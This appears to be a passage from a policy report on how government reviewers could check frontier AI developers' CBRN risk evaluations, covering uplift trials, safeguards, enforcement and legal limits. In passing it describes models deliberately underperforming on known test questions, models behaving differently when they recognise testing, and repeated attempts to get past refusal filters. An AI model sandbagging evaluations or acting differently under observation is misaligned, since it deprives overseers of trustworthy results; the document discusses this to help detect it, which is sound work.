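Calling the framework voluntary is also a weaker defence than usual, now that the administration has used export controls against one developer and got another to hold back a launch. The Center for Democracy and Technology has the better argument about the framework itself.

Results deserve more protection than rules, but the secrecy of results should have limits. Cleared members of Congress and their staff could read a sample of full reviews and check whether the published conclusions matched them. The receiving body could also publish how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and how many secrecy claims it had rejected. These figures would show whether the body was really checking, without revealing any biological details.

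### Sharing results between governments

Most frontier models are available in many countries, so several governments may want the same CBRN results. According to CBS News, Altman has said that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere will become more important as models improve. Submitting results separately to each government multiplies the work and the number of copies of hazardous information.

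Joint testing lets government evaluators share work without relying entirely on each other's summaries. In late 2024, the US and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together and published joint reports. Each institute could use its own methods. The arrangement required the developers' consent and a close relationship between the two governments.

A regulator needs legal permission to pass on a company's submission. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The FRONTIER Act has no clause on sharing submissions with foreign governments. Congress would need to add one that specified which parts could be sent abroad and barred the recipient from passing them on without permission.

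Nuclear results face the tightest limits. The Atomic Energy Act generally allows the United States to share Restricted Data with another government only under a specific agreement. Britain has had one since 1958, but the EU's AI Office has no equivalent. The EU Code of Practice lets signatories redact their model reports where national security laws require it, so an American developer could send the AI Office a full biological section and an almost empty nuclear one. Export controls might also restrict some unclassified technical details.

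For most purposes, governments could share an evaluation's conclusion with other countries without sharing the details. A foreign health agency preparing for misuse needs to know which model is involved, what kind of person it could help, how confident the reviewers are and whether the safeguards work, but it rarely needs the dangerous answers. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model would want more evidence and could ask to run its own questions in the same sealed computer.

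## Judging whether a submission supports its conclusion

To decide whether a full submission supports the developer's conclusion, reviewers must check that the test matches the threat, that the testers drew out the model's full capabilities, that the comparison is fair, that the result is precise enough for the decision, and that the safeguards work. A randomised trial from February 2026 is a good example because it was carefully run and openly reported, yet its main result is easy to misread.

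### A trial of novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with physical laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The investigators kept the tasks separate and used harmless stand-ins, so nobody made a dangerous virus.

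In a randomized trial of 153 people, 76 had the internet without AI, and 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

Suppose a developer submitted this trial as proof that its model gives novices no uplift. Hong and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion, that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase completion but were associated with a modest benefit. A reviewer would have to explain why the developer's claim does not follow from the trial.

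### Matching the test to the threat

The trial is well suited to assessing one threat, a novice working alone who needs hands-on skills to make a known virus. Unlike most uplift trials, it went beyond a written plan. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. But a determined person could take a year over it instead of eight weeks of half-days.

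The trial provides no evidence about people who already have the skills. Anthropic reported separate findings for the two groups when it assessed Claude Sonnet 5. It judged that the model gives limited uplift to people who lack the skills, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people with existing expertise. OpenAI rates its life-science model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High for biological and chemical risk but below Critical, a threshold that largely concerns new kinds of threat. Tests with novices could not establish that a model is below Critical.

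A developer also can't assume that a result for one kind of weapon holds for another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led study in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans covering all four CBRN categories. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which a model had helped with. The model, which was unreleased, met the study's criteria for material uplift only in the radiological plans. If Amazon had tested only biology, as many earlier studies did, it would have missed this uplift.

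### Getting the most out of the model

Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety classifiers, let participants switch freely between models and gave everyone a four-hour course in using AI before randomly assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells is an obvious thing to ask a model about. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

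The trial therefore measured what ordinary students got from the models, which may be well below what the models could provide. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found evidence of such a gap in computer-based work, where models working alone often scored higher than novices using models.

A malicious group might include someone who is very good at using AI, so a reviewer should ask the developer for results from an additional test group coached by people who know the model well. If the developer has no such group, it can still draw a conclusion about ordinary users, but it should state that the conclusion applies only to them.

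### A fair comparison

The comparison in Hong and colleagues' trial is hard to fault. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 later reported occasionally using AI for study help, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

After the laboratory work ended, the investigators lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They said participants had received too little DNA to reach the original target. They made the change before learning who was in which group, so they could not have picked the figure that favoured one side. A reviewer would want dated proof that the change came first.

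Other studies have comparisons that are easier to criticise:

- Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a small trial, without laboratory work, that compared the company's open-weight model Beam with another AI model. It concluded that Beam gave no material uplift. That conclusion concerns only what Beam adds to existing AI. If the other model sits behind a company's filters, Beam could be just as capable and still more dangerous, because its users can remove its refusals.
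- In Amazon's study, one group wrote plans without the model and revised them on a second day with it. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. This would exaggerate uplift.
- Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

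### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The gap between the success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% is not statistically significant, which means that chance could easily produce it if AI made no difference. But the trial could not rule out a considerable difference either. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

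The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. Suppose AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Putting in 0.066 and 0.132 gives 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people per group, whereas the trial had about 76.

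| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 40.4% (planned) | About 70 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (tripled) | About 100 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (doubled) | About 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times) | About 1,640 |

The top row shows how careful investigators ended up with too few participants. They expected far more people to succeed, as did the specialists and forecasters in a companion survey, who predicted 12% and 27%. The investigators also planned a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. That lowers the number needed to detect a doubling to about 250 per group, still more than three times what they had. By their own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

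Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times. This analysis deserves less weight than the main measure because the investigators chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

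The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the investigators tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who fail an early step usually miss the later ones too. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Together, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none.

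The reviewer's judgment should depend on the smallest uplift that would change the decision. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards for a doubling, the trial would be inconclusive, because the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect and a doubling. If the promise applied only to a tripling, the trial would be fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. A developer that never stated this threshold has not shown that its result supports any decision.

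Amazon set its criteria in advance, which is a strength, but those criteria make it hard to find uplift. A measure has to improve by at least 10% of its scale. The improvement also has to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Each condition reduces false alarms, but together they make it easier to miss real uplift. If the correction covered 20 comparisons, for example, the study would need nearly twice as many people to detect the same effect. The groups for each kind of weapon had only about 45 people, so a reviewer should ask how large an effect the biological part could have detected.

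### Benchmarks and the laboratory

Scores on written tests are much more alarming. Zhang and colleagues cite the original study of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

Scores in the harder format have kept rising since o3's 44%. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview, compared with 22.1% for human experts. Mythos Preview's score is 13 points higher than that of o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial.

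People disagree about what such scores predict. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. Scores were also higher with AI in Anthropic's virology trial with Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, the control group averaged 0.27, while the group with an agentic version of the model, which can carry out several steps by itself, averaged 0.68. If AI helps people as much in the laboratory, far more of them could soon attempt dangerous work.

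Hong and colleagues doubt that test scores carry over directly to what beginners can do in a lab. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Skills such as keeping cells uncontaminated may also be easier to learn from a video than from text. Participants in their study had access to models that beat experts on a virology test, yet hardly anyone completed the core tasks.

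The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also finds mixed evidence and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A high score on the virology test is good evidence that a model can explain how to fix a failed experiment, but weak evidence that a beginner using the model will fix one.

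Some laboratory failures, however, began with bad advice from the models, which often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can't assume that a bottleneck from 2025 still exists. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts at a related skill, predicting what a biological sequence does.

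A reviewer of a late-2026 model could reasonably use the trial as an estimate of how often novices succeed with the internet alone, and as a reason not to treat an exam score as a measure of uplift. The reviewer could not use it to conclude that the new model gives no uplift, that its uplift is below 2.62 (the top of the interval), or that its uplift is large. Measuring that uplift requires a new trial with current models and, ideally, coached users.

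Companies release models too often to run an eight-week trial for each one. It would be more realistic to run a large trial every year with the strongest model available, and to use automated tests to check whether later models are far more capable. Several developers could share the cost. Hong and colleagues' trial already had funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Whether the safeguards hold

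If a developer concedes that its model is dangerous without safeguards, its case for release depends on those safeguards. Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers, so their trial cannot show whether the classifiers would have stopped anyone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

A high refusal rate can also be misleading. According to Reflection AI, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across several kinds of harm. If each attempt independently had an 11.1% chance of succeeding, someone who asked ten times would have a 69% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer may be of little use, but a reviewer should still ask how the safeguards perform against someone who keeps trying.

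Even a perfect record in testing leaves some doubt. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, using the common shortcut for a 95% upper limit (three divided by the number of attempts). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, about the model's alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

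After its radiological finding, Amazon trained the model on adversarial examples and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The reviewer should ask how many people took part in the follow-up test. A smaller study is less likely to find a significant difference, so a model could pass the second time only because fewer people tested it.

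### Reviewing before the methods settle

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that parts of OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law rely on measurements that do not exist. She lists CBRN capability among the areas that lack agreed evaluation methods. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop methods later with the companies whose models it tests.

The research supports her complaint. Gupta and colleagues note that CBRN studies differ in their baselines, scoring, definitions of a non-expert and rules for reaching a conclusion. Hong and colleagues add that there is no agreement on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful.

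But reviewers can begin before researchers settle these questions. McCaslin and colleagues argue that detailed reporting helps a young science mature because it lets outsiders criticise methods and build on them. They cite medicine and psychology, where reporting standards helped with similar problems. Khan herself considers transparency reports the part of OpenAI's proposal that Congress could put into practice soonest, since California, the EU and the companies already have templates.

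Reviewers can do much of their work without an agreed method. They can tell whether a trial was large enough, whether the developer fixed its decision rule before seeing the results, and whether the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. They need agreed methods mainly to compare developers or to apply a single pass mark. Congress could therefore require submissions now and wait to set fixed pass marks until reviewers have seen a few dozen submissions.

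Khan's worry about who writes the methods is harder to answer. The companies have much of the expertise, so an agency that excluded them would probably write worse tests. She suggests publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. For CBRN tests, that would mean publishing everything except the questions.

### Finding what the submission leaves out

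A well-argued submission can still be false or incomplete. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A law can punish false statements only after reviewers find them.

Reviewers can check the reported scores against transcripts, notes and marking sheets without reading all of them. If a developer had misreported 2% of its transcripts, a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, although the reviewer would still have to notice the problem. The sample has to come from all the runs, including failed and abandoned ones. Computing logs can show whether the developer ran a test more often than it reported.

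Rerunning an automated test shows whether the reported score was typical. Rerunning it under slightly different conditions often reveals more. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in the laboratory, but university researchers found higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road. A reviewer could similarly rephrase the questions or give the model different tools.

Repeating a human trial for every review costs too much. Reviewers could instead give a sample of the participants' work to a second group of specialists, who would grade it without knowing which participants had used the model.

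The receiving body should keep some questions that no developer has seen. A model that does better on these than on the familiar questions is a warning sign, because a developer that wants its model to look harmless benefits from a low score, unlike someone cheating on most exams.

For example, a model might score 40% on the developer's 200 questions and 60% on 100 new ones. The margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the new questions might be easier. To find out, the reviewer could give both sets to several models from other developers. If those models score about the same on both sets, the developer may have trained its own model to fail or refuse the familiar questions.

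**Staff interviews.** Staff don't always record why they stopped a test or changed a prompt. Reviewers should interview the people who ran the tests separately from their managers and ask which tests they planned, which they dropped and who disagreed with the conclusion. Reviewers should also speak to outside contractors, whose invoices and contracts could reveal a trial that the developer left out of the submission.

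An employee may know of a result that isn't in any file the reviewer can see. Khan thinks whistleblower protection would be among the easiest provisions to write, because financial law and California's SB 53 offer models. But she criticises OpenAI's proposal because it would protect reports about "severe risks" without defining the term. Employees would be safer if the law expressly protected anyone who reported that a developer had omitted or altered a CBRN result. Reviewers also need a secure way to receive classified or hazardous evidence, since an ordinary inbox isn't safe.

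None of these methods will reliably reveal that a developer never ran a particular test, which is another reason to require a minimum set of tests. They also take time, so reviewers should use the more intrusive ones mostly when a mistake would change the outcome.

### The two ways to be wrong

Reviewers can mistakenly clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and the usual statistical conventions guard much more strictly against the second error. In a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, a 5% significance test would wrongly indicate uplift at most one time in twenty if the model gave none. If the model doubled the odds of success, the same test would miss the effect nearly two times in three. Allowing false alarms one time in five would raise the chance of detecting the doubling to about two in three without adding participants.

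Clearing a dangerous model could contribute to an attack that kills many people, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo what someone had already learned from it. The error can also affect later reviews when developers compare new models with old ones. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, so a mistake about Mythos 5 would have carried over to the judgment about Opus 5.

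Holding back a safe model costs the developer sales and deprives users, including medical researchers, of a useful tool. Some users may move to a less careful company's model. If reviewers often raise false alarms, developers will have more reason to run weak tests. The developer will complain about a delay immediately, whereas a wrongly cleared model may cause no visible harm for years. Reviewers will therefore feel more pressure to clear a model than to hold it back, at least until a cleared model causes serious harm.

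A rough calculation can make the trade-off explicit. Suppose that delaying a model until it has stronger safeguards would cost the developer and its users $50 million, and that releasing a dangerous model would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack costing $500 billion, an expected loss of $500 million. On those figures, the delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%, so a reviewer who was 85% sure that the model was safe should still hold it back.

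These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the chance of an attack with much confidence. But the calculation shows that the right standard of proof depends on what happens after a mistake. If the developer planned to publish the weights, which it could never withdraw, the expected loss might be $2 billion, and the delay would be worthwhile at any chance above 2.5%. The same evidence could therefore justify clearing a model to run on the developer's own servers but not clearing the release of its weights.

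## Acting on the review and enforcing the duty

Disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if it can lead to consequences, such as an order to fix the model, a damaging public finding, a fine or a delayed release. Under most current arrangements, nobody has the power to enforce a review that clears a model for hosted use but not for open release.

The reviewers of the Failed Protocols submission correct the model's score from 54% to about 58%, so the developer's own rule requires stronger safeguards before the release on 20 July. If the developer disagrees and wants to keep its standard safeguards, the reviewers' options depend on the law.

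### Powers after the review

| Power | Result if reviewers find a problem | Laws, bills and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and file | Officials know about it | Biden's 2023 order (revoked); SB 53's summaries of internal use; AI Incident Reporting Act |
| Advise | The developer hears the reviewers' view and may ignore it | CAISI's agreements; the June 2026 testing framework, on paper; White House Accord |
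| Publish a finding | Customers, investors and courts can react | Verifiers' reports under the FRONTIER Act |
| Demand correction | The developer must answer, and sometimes comply | FRONTIER Act (an answer); EU AI Act (compliance) |
| Delay | The release waits for a test or a fixed period | American AI Security Act; SAFE AI Act; Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act; Secure A.I. Development Act |
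| Block | The model stays off the market until officials or a court allow it | MONITOR Act; Jayapal's charter system; FRONTIER Act's emergency orders; AI Kill Switch Act; EU AI Act |

Filing a report still has some value, because health and security agencies can prepare for misuse and a later investigator will find a dated record of what the developer knew. Under Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would also have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious reports within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, praised it for informing the government "without dictating how companies innovate". Because the bill would not dictate what companies do, it would not help reviewers who wanted stronger safeguards by 20 July.

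California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let officials sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Keeping the standard safeguards would be a violation if the framework contained the 55% rule, but probably not if the developer had filed the rule only with its submission. Developers therefore have a reason to keep precise cut-offs out of their frameworks unless the law requires them.

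The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives comes closer to compelling a fix, at least for the largest developers. If a verification organisation finds a weakness, it recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer can keep selling the model throughout, but by day 30 it must send the verifier's opinion to the under secretary of commerce for AI security and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

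The government could fine a developer that failed to answer or misrepresented its plans. But the bill lists no penalty for a developer that truthfully says it will do nothing. The under secretary could write rules on when developers must make corrections, although the bill doesn't clearly set a fine for breaking them. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this approach to verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

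Fathom is referring to the bill's emergency orders, which the commerce secretary could use to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this term broadly, as any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to mass harm, including through help with a CBRN weapon. Read literally, this would let the secretary act on a worrying evaluation without evidence that anyone was planning an attack. A court might give the word "imminent" more weight, so Congress should state whether an evaluation result can be enough to justify an order.

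An emergency order can apply to particular users, safeguards or means of access. The secretary could therefore allow a hosted version of a model but forbid the release of its weights, a distinction the reviewers may need.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. But Broadband Breakfast notes that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A CBRN evaluation is structured testing, so a bad result would apparently not count as an incident.

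According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act under Anthropic's draft bill, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a finding like Amazon's, which concerned radiological weapons, would not qualify.

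The European Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an official evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it does not approve models before release, so its strongest powers are of little use once people have copied a model's open weights.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

The American AI Security Act lets a developer release its model if the NSA doesn't finish its review within 30 days, or 60 with the extension. If the NSA finishes in time, the developer can generally release the model only if it carries out the agency's recommendations, MeriTalk reports. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a developer has to wait for a licence, so an unfinished review has the same effect as a refusal unless Congress adds a deadline after which the licence is automatic.

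The Failed Protocols submission arrives on 18 June. Suppose the reviewers are too busy to open it, extend the review on 18 July and run out of time on 17 August. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer can then release the model with its standard safeguards, without anyone having noticed that the AI grader rejected correct answers. A licensing rule would keep the model off the market, but it would also keep out every harmless model still waiting for review.

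The two rules diverge further when a backlog persists, for example if four submissions arrive at the start of every 30-day month and reviewers, taking the oldest first, can finish only three a month.

| Submitted at the start of | Longest wait, release by default | Released without a finished review | Longest wait, licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 60 days | 0 of 4 | 60 days |
| Month 4 | 60 days | 1 of 4 | 90 days |
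| Month 7 | 60 days | 1 of 4 | 120 days |
| Month 13 | 60 days | 1 of 4 | 180 days |

Release by default soon lets one in four models reach the market without a finished review. Reviewers examine every model under licensing, but the queue grows by one model each month.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law also lets developers release a model when the review deadline passes. Khan observes that such a check "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Congress could therefore weaken the law without repealing it, by cutting CAISI's budget. Developers could also submit several models in the same week, so that the deadline passes before CAISI can review them all.

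Licensing creates the opposite danger, that an official could punish a company by ignoring its application. The company would find this harder to challenge than a refusal, which comes with reasons.

The United States has tried both rules for new chemicals. Until 2016, a company could generally start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to make a finding on each chemical before production could start. The Government Accountability Office later found that, from 2017 to 2022, the agency typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews on time.

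The best rule for overdue reviews probably depends on whether the developer can undo the release. If a review is unfinished after 60 days, a hosted model could be released by default under the developer's strongest safeguards, and the reviewers could still order changes when they finished. Developers should release open weights only after a positive finding. A developer whose review was overdue could ask a court to order a decision within, say, 14 days. Reviewers with a backlog should examine the most capable models first, so that any model released by default is likely to be one of the less dangerous ones.

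The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also favour the developer if officials are slow. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, the secretary has until day 40 to decide, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the provisional order lapses first, the secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.

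### What a violation costs

| Law or bill | Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Missing or false report; breach of the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Breach of a provider's duties; misleading information; refusal of access | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
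| FRONTIER Act, reporting and verification | Late, missing or knowingly false report; refusal to cooperate with a verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Breach of an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Breach of its rules; defiance of an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day |
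| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Deployment without taking part in the testing programme | At least $1 million a day |

For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum fine equals about 18 minutes of revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, filing a report 30 days late could cost the developer $30 million, or about nine hours of revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be $900 million, or 11 days of revenue.

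A fine deters a developer if the amount, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the developer gains by breaking the law. In the earlier example of a trial that a developer might skip, a worrying result cost $40 million in delayed sales and legal claims. Suppose a developer hides such a result:

- SB 53's $1 million could never outweigh the gain, even if the state caught every offender.
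- Under the FRONTIER Act, a false report that stood for 200 days could cost $200 million. That would be enough if the chance of detection was above 20%.
- The EU's maximum would be enough at any chance above about 4.4%. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the figure would rise to 44%.

The FRONTIER Act calculation assumes that a false report is a new violation every day until the developer corrects it. A defence lawyer would argue that the developer made one false statement on one day. Congress could settle the question with one sentence specifying how to count violations.

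Maximum fines take up a much larger share of a small company's revenue. For a developer that earns $30 million a year, the EU's maximum of €15 million is roughly half its annual revenue, and a fine of $1 million a day would equal all of it within a month. Regulators and courts can impose less, but a company worried about fines will plan for the maximum.

A law that forbids releasing a model without a submission hardly needs large fines for late or missing ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has such a rule, according to Biometric Update: a developer that stays out of its testing programme may not deploy its model. The bill does not set a pass mark, though, so a developer could take part, do badly and still release the model. Heavy penalties matter most for false submissions, because a developer that lies can release its model on schedule.

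Personal liability may deter lying better than a fine that shareholders pay. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Representative Jayapal's charter proposal would require executives to sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast. But an executive who fears prison may prefer not to hear bad news, so a certification should cover which tests the company ran as well as their results.

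Penalties also depend on who can sue. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue if they have opted in to receive reports. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case has to stop while the federal one continues. The federal government could therefore protect a company by filing its own case and pursuing it leniently.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it successfully against disclosure laws. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state attorney general, who would publish the reports. The companies had to explain whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. X Corp. sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the federal appeals court for the western states held that these provisions were probably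 unconstitutional because they forced companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

In December 2025, xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. A developer could challenge a requirement to publish a CBRN report on the same grounds.

A developer that challenged the disclosure duty as compelled speech would have a weak case against some parts of a report and a stronger case against others. Courts have long let governments require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about products, a standard set in a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising. The number of questions in a test, the score and the margin of error fit that description fairly well. A statement that a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable looks more like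 an opinion.

Confidential submission should be easier to defend, because the company isn't addressing the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to a regulator, partly because the regulator was the only audience.

Confidentiality does not fully remove the problem. A few weeks before the *X Corp.* ruling, the same court ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* on a law requiring online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The reports were confidential, but the court still found the requirement probably unconstitutional. It objected that the state was making companies give opinions on content and pushing them to censor it. A developer could argue that a CBRN review pushes it to censor answers about biology. The government would reply that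 preventing mass killing is about as strong a justification as there is, and that it is asking for test results rather than views on lawful speech. The government's argument seems stronger, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on this for AI evaluations.

Legislators can reduce the risk of a compelled-speech lawsuit by requiring developers to submit facts and having the receiving body write and publish the conclusion, since a government that publishes its own finding compels nobody to speak. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the largest developers to post the verifier's report on their own websites. If the Commerce Department posted it, the public would be just as well informed and developers would have fewer grounds to sue.

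Blocking the release of weights would raise a different First Amendment question. An open-weight developer could argue that weights, like computer code, are a form of expression, and that courts rarely let the government stop publication in advance.

### Federal override of state laws

Federal proposals have already failed because of disagreement over state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add one to the annual defence bill also failed, Tech Times reports.

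The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state rules on developing AI models for three years unless Congress renewed the override. It would have left in place general laws and rules on deployed models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

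The FRONTIER Act's ban on "new substantive obligations" is narrower but has no expiry date. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* interprets the ban as giving the federal framework precedence over new state laws. But the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, so a developer could argue that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties, including parts of SB 53.

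The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law protect developers of any AI model, but its duties apply only above its compute threshold. The invented open-weight developer, which falls below the threshold, would have no federal duty to disclose its CBRN results, and states could not impose a duty of their own. Whatever Congress decides about overlapping rules, it should not stop states from covering developers that federal law leaves out.

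Supporters of a single national rule say that state laws multiply paperwork and may conflict. Opponents reply that a federal law barring stricter state rules would freeze protection at whatever Congress could agree on in one year. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu accepts that federal rules can displace state ones but would reject a bill that barred stricter state rules. He is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states go further.

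Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would also let states keep stricter laws, but deciding what counts as stricter would be difficult. A state law might require a shorter report than the federal law but require it a month earlier, and somebody would have to rule on which law protects people better.

Governments could avoid most of the duplication by accepting the same submission of CBRN results. SB 53 already lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirement by following a federal rule that California has designated as equivalent.

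### Slowing American companies

Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Her complaint about inconsistent state rules does not apply to a single federal review. The broader worry is that any review gives Chinese developers time to catch up.

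A fixed 30-day review delays each release by about a month, but the delay does not build up from one model to the next, because a developer can train its next model while reviewers examine the current one. This is a better reply to concerns about slowing innovation than Gottheimer's, which is more of a slogan than an argument. He says that his American AI Security Act "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" and would help the country win the race "the right way" (New Jersey 101.5).

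The reply fails if the queue keeps growing, as it does in the licensing column above, where the longest wait reaches six months. It is also weaker for a review before internal deployment, because companies use their newest models to help build the next ones. So the concern about China is a good reason to fund the reviewers properly and to keep the main CBRN review at release.

Dario Amodei shares some of the worry. He wrote in an outline for legislation, published on 30 November, that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He still repeated his September call for a slowdown, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

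### Political control over releases

An official with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to block a political opponent's model. This fear became more concrete in the summer, when the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress recounts that Sam Altman announced this as "bad news" and said the company was working with officials towards general availability. The public never saw a written finding that the company or anyone else could dispute.

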